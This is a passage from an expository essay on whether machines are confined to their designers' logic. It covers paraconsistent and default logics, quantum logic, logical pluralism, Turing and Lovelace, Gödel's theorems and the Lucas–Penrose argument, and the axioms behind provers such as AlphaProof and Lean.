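Allen and colleagues tested the program on a small database about the safety of medicines, with 200 facts and 28 general rules. They made some of the rules deliberately wrong, including one saying that benzodiazepines, the class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and found 92 that clashed with the language model's answers. For instance, it had derived that all 25 opioids in the database were non-addictive. It flagged the disputed conclusions and carried on with the rest. A classical theorem prover given both sides of those clashes could have proved any statement, however absurd, though a simpler program that only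 applied the 28 rules might never have done so. Because the researchers planted the errors, the test shows that the method works but not how much it would help with real, untidy hospital records.

### Default rules and taking conclusions back

In Belnap's logic a new report can turn "told true" into "told both", but it never removes a conclusion. In classical logic too, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add any others. Logicians call this monotonicity, and everyday reasoning isn't monotonic.

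In a non-monotonic logic, new information can force the withdrawal of an earlier conclusion. Default rules work this way. An example is "if it is a weekday, and nothing known implies that the library is closed, conclude that the library is open". Someone who knows only that it is Tuesday can use this rule to conclude that the library is open. If they then learn that it is a public holiday and that the library closes on public holidays, the rule no longer applies and they withdraw the conclusion, even though it is still Tuesday.

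In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers devised logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, because classical logic handles exceptions badly. If a robot had the classical rule "on weekdays the library is open" and learned that the library was closed for a weekday holiday, it would have a contradiction. Researchers could write the holiday into the rule, but they would also need exceptions for floods, strikes and power cuts, and the robot would have to prove that none of these had happened before it could conclude that the library was open. Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, argues that the strict necessity Aristotle demanded of a proof suits mathematics and theoretical science but is the wrong standard for AI, which needs conclusions that it can later give up.

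Belnap's four values can also be combined with default reasoning. Han (2020), in *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming*, adds them to answer set programming, which has two kinds of "not". One means that a statement is false, and the other means only that the program has no grounds for it. The difference matters when deciding whether to walk across a railway line, because having no grounds to believe a train is coming is not the same as knowing that none is.

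Default logic is arguably not a rival to classical logic, because nobody claims that its premises guarantee its conclusions. A classical logician can use a default rule to decide whether to walk to the library and still prove theorems classically. But people's everyday reasoning is much closer to default reasoning than to textbook deduction, so a machine that reasoned only classically would, in this respect, be less human than one that also used defaults.

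### Quantum logic and the distributive law

The distributive law lets us infer "(A and B) or (A and C)" from "A and (B or C)". For example, if Ann is at home and is either upstairs or downstairs, then she is either at home and upstairs or at home and downstairs. In 1936 the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann argued that quantum mechanics calls for a logic without this law.

Quantum logic takes its "and" and "or" from the mathematics of quantum mechanics, which represents the state of a physical system as an arrow in an abstract space. A test on the system corresponds to a line, a plane or some higher-dimensional equivalent through the arrow's starting point. The system is certain to pass if the arrow lies within that line or plane. "And" is simple because the arrow can lie within two planes at once. "Or" is harder because two lines together do not make a plane, so no single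 test corresponds to them. The nearest test is the one for the plane that contains both lines, and quantum logic uses that as its "or".

In Bacciagaluppi's example, three different lines, P, Q and R, pass through one point on a sheet of paper, and an arrow lies along P. P is therefore true. "Q or R" is also true, because in quantum logic it means that the arrow lies somewhere in the plane of the paper. So "P and (Q or R)" is true. But P and Q meet only at the point, and no arrow fits inside a point, so "P and Q" is never true. The same holds for "P and R", so "(P and Q) or (P and R)" is false and the distributive law fails. *Distribution can be Dropped* (Toader, 2024) gives a version with a particle's position and momentum. The particle has a definite position, and it is true in the quantum sense that it has one momentum or another, but it has no particular momentum together with that position.

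In 1968 Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics had shown the distributive law of logic to be false. He compared this to general relativity, which had led physicists to give up Euclidean geometry as a description of space. He held that "or" had always had its quantum meaning, though nobody had noticed. He also expected the change in logic to resolve the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, such as Schrödinger's cat, which the theory seems to leave neither alive nor dead.

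The main objection, which Bacciagaluppi credits to Michael Dummett, is that physicists can introduce a new "or" without giving up the old one. When the arrow lies along P, it is false that it lies along Q or along R in the ordinary sense of "or", but true that it lies in the plane containing them. These two statements leave nothing puzzling about the drawing, and the ordinary "or" still obeys the distributive law. Putnam needed to show that the quantum "or" replaces the ordinary one, and he can't show that from the physics alone.

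Putnam eventually conceded that we can take quantum mechanics as a true description of the world without changing our logic. Almost everyone now agrees that quantum logic would not have removed the paradoxes either. Whether quantum logic could replace classical logic is still an open question, and Bacciagaluppi thinks the answer depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. If particles always have exact positions, as they do in the de Broglie–Bohm theory, quantum logic can only exist alongside classical logic. On the many-worlds interpretation, one can argue that the classical "or" emerges from the quantum one.

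Ian Rumfitt argued that any proof that the distributive law fails must rely on that law, which makes the proof circular. Toader replies that a suitable account of what quantum statements mean removes the circularity, so someone could rationally switch to quantum logic, though nobody has to. Drozdowska points out in *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic* that the criticisms of Putnam's argument don't rule out experience giving us a reason to change our logic in some other way.

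### Is there one correct logic?

Monism about logic, the view that exactly one logic is correct, doesn't imply that the correct logic is classical. Putnam, for example, was a monist in 1968, and intuitionists who think that classical mathematicians are mistaken are monists too.

The German philosopher Rudolf Carnap took the opposite attitude in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). According to his principle of tolerance, anyone may build whatever logic they like, as long as they state its rules clearly. We can ask which logic is most useful for a given purpose, but there is no further question about which is correct. On his view, different logics belong to different artificial languages, so people who use them don't really contradict each other.

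In *Logical Pluralism* (2006), Jc Beall and Greg Restall defended a bolder pluralism, in which several logics are correct even for the same sentences in the same language. An argument is valid, they say, if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, but "case" is not precise. If cases are complete and consistent ways for the whole world to be, we get classical logic. If they are stages in constructing a piece of mathematics, with some questions not yet settled, we get intuitionistic logic. If they are situations that can leave things out or contain contradictions, we get a relevance logic in which contradictions do not imply everything. Beall and Restall see no reason to pick one of these as the real meaning of "valid".

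Graham Priest and others have raised a serious objection to logical pluralism. Someone might know that certain premises are true, and a conclusion might follow from them in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic. If classical logic is one of the correct logics, then true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and it would be perverse not to believe it, even though it does not follow intuitionistically. So it seems that whenever we want to know what is true, we should always use the stronger logic, which leaves no use for the pluralist's other correct logics.

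A pluralist can answer that intuitionistic logic is for a different question. Someone who wants to extract a program from a proof needs to know whether the premises supply a construction, and knowing that the argument is classically valid doesn't settle that. This is correct, but a monist can agree, since nobody denied that constructions are worth studying. The answer defends pluralism by making it a much less surprising view than it first seemed.

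### Putting one logic inside another

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped in the seventeenth century for a universal language in which philosophers could settle their disputes by calculating. Benzmüller (2017), in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, observes that we instead have a growing "zoo" of logics. He proposes to unite many of them by translating them into classical higher-order logic, a version of classical logic in which statements can be about properties and functions as well as individual things. Good software for proving theorems in higher-order logic already exists, so one program can then reason in many logics.

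His method is easiest to see with modal logic, the extended logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". Logicians usually explain these words with possible worlds. "Necessarily A" is true at a world w if A is true at every world that counts as possible from w. Benzmüller turns each modal statement into a property that worlds can have. "A and B" becomes the property of being a world where A holds and B holds. "Necessarily A" becomes the property that w has when A holds at every v such that R(w, v), where R(w, v) means that v is possible from w. Putting these together, "necessarily (A and B)" becomes

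∀v (R(w, v) → (A(v) ∧ B(v)))

or in words, "for every world v, if v is possible from w, then A holds at v and B holds at v". This is an ordinary classical formula with no "necessarily" in it. From it a classical theorem prover can derive that A holds at every v that is possible from w, which is the translation of "necessarily A".

Deviant logics can be translated too. In 1933 Kurt Gödel showed how to read intuitionistic logic as a modal logic, whose worlds we can think of as stages in a mathematician's work. On this reading, "A or not A" means roughly that either she has already established A or she will not establish it at any later stage. That is false if she has not yet proved A but will next week. A classical logician can agree that this is not a law of logic and still accept excluded middle. Belnap's logic is easier to translate. We replace each statement with two classical ones, "some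 source has asserted A" and "some source has denied A", and let "not" swap them. Allen and colleagues' program uses a related logic, and they note that doubling the vocabulary in this way translates it into classical logic.

Classical logic can contain the others, but translation works in the other direction too. In intuitionistic logic, one cannot prove "A or not A" in general, but one can prove "not not (A or not A)". Suppose "A or not A" were false. Then A would be false, because if A were true, "A or not A" would be true. But if A is false, then "not A" is true, so "A or not A" is true, which contradicts the supposition. By adding double negations in suitable places, an intuitionist can translate all of classical first-order logic and prove the translation of every classical theorem. If containing other logics made a logic universal, there would be at least two universal logics, and they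 would disagree about excluded middle.

A translation also changes what a statement is about. An intuitionist who says "A or not A" may be talking about numbers, while the translated statement is about stages in somebody's research. The classical logician can still use the translation to predict which arguments the intuitionist will accept, without accepting intuitionistic logic. Benzmüller's reasons for choosing classical higher-order logic are mostly practical. It is simple and expressive, and the tools exist. He says that any richer logic containing it would do, provided the tools were as good. The host logic is therefore better described as a convenient notation than as a universal logic, although it lets people work out exactly what follows in a logic they reject.

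Allen and colleagues' program is therefore a machine with a non-classical consequence relation, and anyone with some training in logic could write another. But people worked out the rules of these logics, mostly before any machine ran them, and other people can learn, debate and translate those rules. If a machine devised a new logic and wrote down its rules or what its statements mean, there is a good chance we could learn, debate and translate that logic too. A trained neural network is harder, because before translating its logic we would have to find out whether its inferences follow stable rules.

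## Whether a program is confined to its programmer's rules

People chose the rules of every non-classical reasoning program described so far. This suits the common view that a machine cannot get beyond the logic of whoever programmed it. The argument for that view goes like this:

1. A machine only carries out its program.
2. The program embodies its designer's logic.
3. So the machine's reasoning cannot depart from its designer's logic.

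The first premise is true of any machine that is working properly. The second can mean two things, and the argument depends on the less plausible meaning.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G of her accompanying *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate any new truth.

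The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in two ways in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). First, he said that machines surprised him all the time. Nobody sees at once everything that follows from the facts they know, though people imagine that they do. Turing had put a short program on the Manchester computer that returned a number for any sixteen-digit number it was given, and he defied anyone to predict the next output from earlier ones.

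This is a good answer to the claim that machines never produce anything new, but it does little to show that a machine could develop a different logic. A person who invents a board game may not know the best opening move, and a computer that finds it is still playing by the inventor's rules.

Turing's second answer was that a machine could learn. He suggested building a simple "child machine" instead of programming an adult mind, and educating it partly by rewards and punishments, as in reinforcement learning. He noticed that this seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to determine how it will react whatever happens to it, and so shouldn't change. His explanation was that the rules that change in learning are less "pretentious" ones, which hold only for a while. He drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can pass and repeal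 ordinary laws while the Constitution stays the same.

Suppose a program keeps a scored list of inference rules in its memory. The list includes modus ponens and the fallacy of inferring A from "if A then B" and B, as in "If it has rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it has rained." The program has three fixed instructions: use the applicable rule with the highest score, add a point to its score after a reward, and subtract one after a punishment. If a careless teacher keeps rewarding the fallacy and punishing modus ponens, the program will come to reason fallaciously about every subject, even though its three instructions have not changed and its programmer may be an excellent logician.

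Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what was going on inside it, so he found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

### The universal machine and the Church–Turing thesis

A fixed program can behave in very different ways because a computer can store rules as data. One of Turing's examples is a wheel with three positions. Every second it clicks round to the next position, unless someone is holding a lever that stops it, and a lamp lights up when it reaches the third. A small table can describe the whole machine:

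| | at position 1 | at position 2 | at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **lever off** | go to 2 | go to 3 | go to 1 |
| **lever on** | stay at 1 | stay at 2 | stay at 3 |
| **lamp** | dark | dark | lit |

A computer can imitate the wheel by looking up the positions of the wheel and lever in a table, writing down the wheel's next position, and repeating. The program contains no instructions about wheels or traffic, and it will imitate a set of traffic lights if given a table for them.

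Turing had worked out the general version of this in 1936. He described simple imaginary devices, now called Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite list of instructions. He showed that one of them, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if its tape contains that machine's instructions. Modern computers are universal in this sense, apart from having limited memory. According to Turing, Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal too, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated a learning machine, though he suspected this had not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

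The usual answer to how much a universal machine can do is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out every method that logicians call effective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and needs no insight or ingenuity and no equipment beyond paper and pencil. Long multiplication is an example.

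The Church-Turing thesis links an informal idea to an exact one, so it isn't an ordinary theorem. The main reason to believe it is that Church and Turing started from very different definitions, which turned out to describe exactly the same mathematical functions.

Checking a proof in a formal system is an effective method, since it only involves comparing lines of symbols with the axioms and rules. A computer can therefore do it for any formal system. It can also list the theorems by going through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, checking whether each string is a proof, and printing the last line if it is. The program will eventually print every theorem, though some may take longer than the age of the universe.

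The program works whether or not its author believes in the rules. An intuitionist could write it with the rules of classical logic, including excluded middle. A classical logician could give it Belnap's rules and some contradictory premises, and it would print what follows from them in Belnap's logic.

### A working computer that prints contradictions

Suppose a programmer gives this program classical logic and the usual axioms of arithmetic. She also means to type in that n × 1 = n for every number n, but she hits the wrong key and types n × 0 = n. Sooner or later the program prints these lines:

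- 1 × 0 = 0, from the usual axioms
- 1 × 0 = 1, from the mistyped axiom
- 0 = 1, from the two lines above
- 0 ≠ 1, from the usual axioms
- 0 = 1 or 2 + 2 = 5, from the third line
- 2 + 2 = 5, from the fourth and fifth lines

The machine can derive any other statement of arithmetic with the same trick. Although it prints both "0 = 1" and "0 ≠ 1", its hardware works correctly. At every step, the processor compares the symbols correctly and goes on to the right instruction, and no memory cell ever holds both a 0 and a 1.

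Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a machine fails to work as designed, from "errors of conclusion", in which it prints something false. An error of conclusion is possible only once somebody has given the printed symbols a meaning. He pointed out that a machine working as designed might still type "0 = 1" repeatedly.

Logicians have made worse mistakes than this programmer's. In 1932 Church told Kurt Gödel that he did not expect Gödel's theorems to apply to a system Church had invented. Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that system inconsistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A computer faithfully following Church's rules would have produced statements that contradicted nearly everything he believed.

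The second premise of the confinement argument therefore confuses the rules that operate the machine with the rules that its conclusions follow. The designer has to reason about the operating rules when she writes the program, probably using ordinary logic, but the program can still draw conclusions by rules that she rejects or has never thought about.

A person typed in the axioms in this example, including the mistake, but a program could also generate them. A formal system has a finite description, so a program could produce such descriptions one after another and list the theorems of each. It would eventually reach systems that nobody has considered. Nearly all of them would be worthless, and the program would have no basis for choosing among them. It is therefore easy to make a machine follow a new logic, but much harder to make one that finds a worthwhile one.

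### What no program can compute

In 1936 Church and Turing showed independently that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is provable, even in classical first-order logic. The theorem-listing program eventually prints every theorem, but if a statement hasn't appeared after a year, it may still appear later or it may never appear.

It is easier to prove the closely related result that no program can always work out whether a given program, with a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H predicts that the program will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts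 the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

This limit applies to a program whatever logic its designer accepts, whether classical, intuitionistic or another. It also applies to a person who follows exact rules with pencil and paper, since the Church–Turing thesis was originally about such people. A program subject to the limit can still list the theorems of any formal system. It can't escape the limit by rewriting itself, because the rewriting is part of its computation.

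The Church–Turing thesis leaves open whether some physical process could do more than a Turing machine. Németi and his colleagues have described a computer that would use the way gravity slows time to determine whether programs stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think humans might be able to build one. Nobody has built one yet, and the machines called AI are ordinary digital computers.

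### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The best-known attempt to show that a machine is trapped in its own logic relies on Gödel's theorems. Exactly stated, the theorems are these:

1. If F is a consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then there is a statement in the language of F that F neither proves nor disproves.
2. If F is a consistent formal system in which one can carry out slightly more arithmetic, then F does not prove that F is consistent.

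Seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem. The theorems hold whether the system uses classical or intuitionistic logic. But they don't apply to every interesting system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arithmetic of addition alone is complete, and so is a standard version of Euclidean geometry.

Gödel's proof starts by giving every symbol, statement and proof a code number. "This list of lines is a proof of that statement" then becomes a claim about how two numbers are related. F can do arithmetic, so it can prove or disprove any particular claim of this kind. F can therefore express facts about its own proofs, although its language refers only to numbers.

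Next, Gödel constructed a statement G that is linked to its own code number, g. F proves

G ↔ ¬Provable(g)

or in words, "G is true if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G". People often gloss G as "I am not provable", though strictly G is a statement about numbers, and F proves only that the two sides are both true or both false.

Suppose F proved G. Then some number would be the code of a proof of G, and F could prove this by arithmetic. From the equivalence F could then derive "not G", and it would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. In that case no number is the code of a proof of G. G is equivalent to that statement, so G is true.

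Gödel needed an assumption a little stronger than consistency to show that F doesn't prove "not G" either. In 1936 Rosser found a slightly different statement for which consistency is enough.

The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this argument inside F. If F contains enough arithmetic, it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which we have just seen is impossible if F is consistent.

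### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorems show the mind is not a machine. He reasoned that a machine has a finite number of parts and types of operation, so we could write down its operations as rules for getting from one line of symbols to another. The statements it can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system F. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine can never produce F's Gödel sentence G, but a person who follows Gödel's argument can see that G is true.

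An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas points out that this makes a new machine, whose system has its own unprovable sentence. The engineer could even program the machine to keep adding these sentences forever, but a finite rule would have to generate them, and the system including that rule would still have an unprovable sentence.

Turing had considered a similar argument in 1950 and was not impressed. He thought that a person who finds a question one machine fails has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine, and that some other machine may be able to answer it. Lucas replied that he was trying to show only that no mind is the same as any machine, not that minds are better than machines, and one failure per machine is enough to show that.

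The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument from Gödel in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain and that we will need new physics to understand it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, critics such as Drew McDermott think this theory has little support if that argument fails.

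### Whether anyone can see that G is true

Most philosophers and logicians think the argument fails, chiefly for a reason Hilary Putnam gave in 1960. Gödel's proof shows that *if* F is consistent, G is true. A machine that reasons in F can prove this too, as the proof of the second theorem shows. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that G is true, which requires knowing that F is consistent.

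The programmer who mistyped an axiom shows how this can go wrong. She thinks her system is consistent, so if someone explains Gödel's theorem to her, she will conclude that the system's sentence G is true and that her computer can never print it. She will have the same feeling as Lucas of knowing a truth the machine cannot prove. But the mistyped axiom has made her system inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, so the computer will eventually print G. Because G is true only if there is no proof of it, G is false.

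In response to this objection, Lucas admitted that nobody can prove their own consistency in the way the argument would ideally need, but he thought it reasonable for people to claim it. He argued that people make mistakes but withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce both, along with every other statement. He added that people have to assume they are consistent to think at all.

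The trouble with this reply is that people can want to get rid of contradictions and still have them. Church wanted a consistent system, but the one he produced was inconsistent. Nor will every machine with contradictory information assert everything. Belnap's logic prevents this with rules that apply in every case, so it isn't open to Lucas's complaint about machines that accept an inference on one occasion and refuse it on another to avoid embarrassment.

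We have good reasons to believe that some familiar systems are consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that the standard system of arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that the system itself cannot prove. But a machine whose axioms included Gentzen's principle could give the same proof, and anyone who doubts arithmetic may doubt the principle too. Lucas needs a much broader ability to recognise consistency in whatever system a machine uses, however complicated.

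Paul Benacerraf found another gap in Lucas's argument in 1967. To write down a system's sentence G, you have to know its exact axioms and rules. Each of us may be a machine whose program is too complicated for us to work out. We would then each have a sentence that we cannot prove, but we couldn't find out which one it is, so we couldn't apply Lucas's argument to ourselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered in 1996 that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. That help may be enough for many systems, but it is hardly obvious that it would be enough for a complete description of a human mind.

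In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose tried a version that doesn't require anyone to examine F from the outside. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything I can come to know by reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. The same goes for F′, which is F with the extra assumption that I am F.
4. So I know that the unprovable sentence of F′ is true.
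5. But if I am F, then F′ captures what I can know, and F′ cannot prove that sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest point in Penrose's argument is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound, and he has tried to show that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. McDermott objected that mathematicians don't behave like sound formal systems. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody showed that it was wrong until 1890. Penrose answered that only "unassailable" conclusions count, not correctable mistakes. But Kempe's proof must have seemed unassailable to many people for eleven years, and it is not clear how they could have told that it wasn't. The logician Solomon Feferman also found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's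 theorem, and Penrose published a reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A similar problem is easy to construct for a human. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can agree with it, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas is confined to a logic that other people can go beyond.

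Gödel argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that nobody could ever solve. He believed the first, because he thought it would be irrational for human reason to ask questions it could never answer, but he acknowledged that his theorems do not rule out the second.

### Fallible machines

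The argument so far depends on the assumption that a machine asserts only what it can prove. Turing expected that a machine that had learned from a teacher would be fallible, because learned processes never give completely certain results. If such a machine guesses, accepting some statements on weak evidence and retracting them when they cause problems, it might accept G without a proof.

Lucas argued that a machine that corrects its own mistakes is still subject to Gödel's theorem. He reasoned that it must accept and drop statements either at random, which would make it no model of intelligence, or by definite rules, to which we can apply Gödel's method.

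This argument is too quick. A program could list everything the machine ever asserts, but the list would include mistakes that the machine later withdraws, so it may well be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. The statements that the machine never withdraws may be consistent. But there may be no program that can list them, since the machine could still withdraw a statement tomorrow that it has kept for years. If there is no such program, these statements are not the theorems of a formal system, and the theorem as Gödel proved it doesn't apply to them either.

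The machine is still a computer, so it can't do what the program H was supposed to do, but it isn't restricted to the theorems of one consistent system that its designer picked.

### The confinement that survives

Even if Lucas were right about humans, his argument would give little support to the view that a machine must keep its designer's logic. The machine cannot prove a particular truth about numbers, but it could take that truth as a new axiom without changing its rules of inference. Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complicated device might turn out to have a mind of its own, though he said it would then no longer be "a machine within the meaning of the act".

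A digital computer cannot compute what no program can compute, and it follows its lowest-level instructions at every step, however much it learns. It is confined in this sense, but these limits still allow it to reason by any formal logic.

People can confine a machine much more tightly. For example, the designer of the program that scores its inference rules could remove the scoring and store the rules in memory that the program can only read. The program would then draw conclusions by those rules and no others until somebody changed them. If the program can write to the list of rules, the conclusions it ends up drawing depend on its instructions for changing the list and on what its teacher rewards.

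## How the choice of axioms and proof checker limits machine mathematics

Several companies have built provers that learn from experience. A neural network proposes the steps of a proof, a separate program checks them against the axioms and inference rules of a formal system, and training rewards the network only for proofs that pass. Training may greatly change which steps the network proposes, but the formal system stays the same. What such a prover could discover depends partly on the system's axioms and partly on other factors, such as which problems people give it.

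### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof, a well-documented prover of this kind, writes its proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the system combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, with proofs that Lean accepts taking the place of won games.

People have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, so the developers first trained another model to translate problems into Lean, starting with about a million. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper on the method, reports 80 million formal statements, presumably because the translator produced many versions of each problem. AlphaProof then searches for steps that prove or disprove each statement. Whenever Lean accepts a result, training makes the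 network more likely to propose steps like the ones that worked, which helps it with harder problems. Even a bad translation can be useful, since the network can learn from disproving a false statement.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them by hand. These included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. During the contest, AlphaProof made up variations of the problems and trained on them until it found a full solution. A companion program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

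Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Olympiad problems have solutions that a well-trained school student can follow, so Lean's axioms were not the obstacle.

### Goodstein's theorem

Some axioms are too weak to prove some theorems. Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers, combines basic facts about addition and multiplication with induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number.

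In 1944 the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein described an unusual sequence. It starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with every exponent written the same way. The next term comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1. The term after that comes from writing the result using powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on.

Suppose we start with 4, which is 2². Changing the 2s to 3s gives 3³, or 27, and subtracting 1 gives the next term, 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. Changing the 3s to 4s gives 42, and subtracting 1 gives the term after that, 41.

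| Base | Term written in that base | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2² | 4 |
| 3 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | 60 |
| 6 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 2 × 7² + 7 + 4 | 109 |

The terms grow for an extremely long time, but the sequence eventually falls to 0. The number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from.

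The multipliers from the second row on show why this one does. They go 2, 2, 2, then 2, 2, 1, then 2, 2, 0, then 2, 1, 5, then 2, 1, 4. The last one counts down. After it reaches 0, the middle one drops by 1 and the last one jumps up, but only to a finite number, and then it counts down again. The first multiplier never rises, so all three eventually reach 0.

With larger starting numbers the exponents get complicated too, and tracking the countdown requires infinite ordinals, which continue counting past all the finite numbers. Goodstein's proof relies on the fact that a descending sequence of ordinals always stops. Standard set theory can prove the theorem, but in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot. The principle it lacks is essentially the one Gentzen used to prove arithmetic consistent.

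A prover like AlphaProof, if trained with Peano arithmetic in place of Lean, could in principle prove that the Goodstein sequence starting from 4, or from any other particular number, reaches 0. But however long it trained, it would never earn a reward for proving the general theorem that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It couldn't refute the theorem either, because the theorem is true and Peano arithmetic proves only truths.

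### What Lean can and cannot prove

Lean uses a much stronger system, a type theory called the Calculus of Inductive Constructions with a few added axioms. In this theory a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so modus ponens amounts to applying a function. A fairly small program called the kernel checks a proof by testing whether the object has the right type, regardless of whether a person or a neural network wrote it.

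The computer scientist Mario Carneiro told the Lean community (2021) that he had proved Lean's logical system equiconsistent with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the assumption that there are n inaccessible cardinals for every finite n. This means that if either system is consistent, so is the other. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. nLab's *inaccessible cardinal* explains that ZFC therefore cannot prove that one exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

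Equiconsistent systems can still prove different things. If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though that axiom is then false. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) give this example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, then prove a result about Lean that is stronger than equiconsistency. They show that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same theorems of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Goodstein's theorem and the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, can both be stated in second-order arithmetic. With suitable coding, so can much of the mathematics of the real numbers.

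For these statements, a prover trained on set theory and one trained on Lean could reach exactly the same theorems, as long as the set theory includes the inaccessible cardinals. This is true even though a set and an object of a type are quite different things.

The ZFC axioms and the Lean proof checker would both leave some questions open. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. His conjecture that no infinite set has a size in between is called the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Carneiro told the Lean community (2024) that Lean cannot settle it either.

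Mathematicians agree that Goodstein's theorem is true and know which principles prove it, but they disagree about the continuum hypothesis, and some doubt that it has a correct answer. If a machine output the claim that the hypothesis is true, it would have gone beyond Lean's axioms, but no calculation could show whether the claim was right.

### Proofs that provide an example

A formal system also affects which proofs of a theorem are allowed. A checker for constructive mathematics would reject the classical proof that an irrational power of an irrational number can be rational, because that proof does not show which of its two candidate examples works.

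A different proof passes because it gives both numbers and never uses excluded middle. The first number is √2, and the second, b, is the power to which we must raise 2 to get 9. Raising √2 to the power b gives the square root of 9, which is 3. The number b is irrational because if it were a fraction p/q, then 2 to the power p would equal 9 to the power q, and an even number would equal an odd one.

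A prover rewarded only for constructive proofs would have to find something like this second argument. It would miss the classical theorems that have no constructive proof.

Lean accepts proofs that use the axiom of choice as well as proofs that avoid it. This axiom, one of three that Lean's documentation lists as important to ordinary mathematics, supplies an object of some kind from the mere fact that one exists. According to Lean's textbook, users must mark a definition "noncomputable" if it relies on choice to produce an object. Lean's library also derives excluded middle from choice. Lean's reference manual describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and someone training a prover could use it to reward only proofs that avoid choice. The restriction would then come from the trainer, since the checker would accept much more.

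### How axioms change the length of a proof

A prover running on a real computer also has to find proofs short enough to write down. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously.

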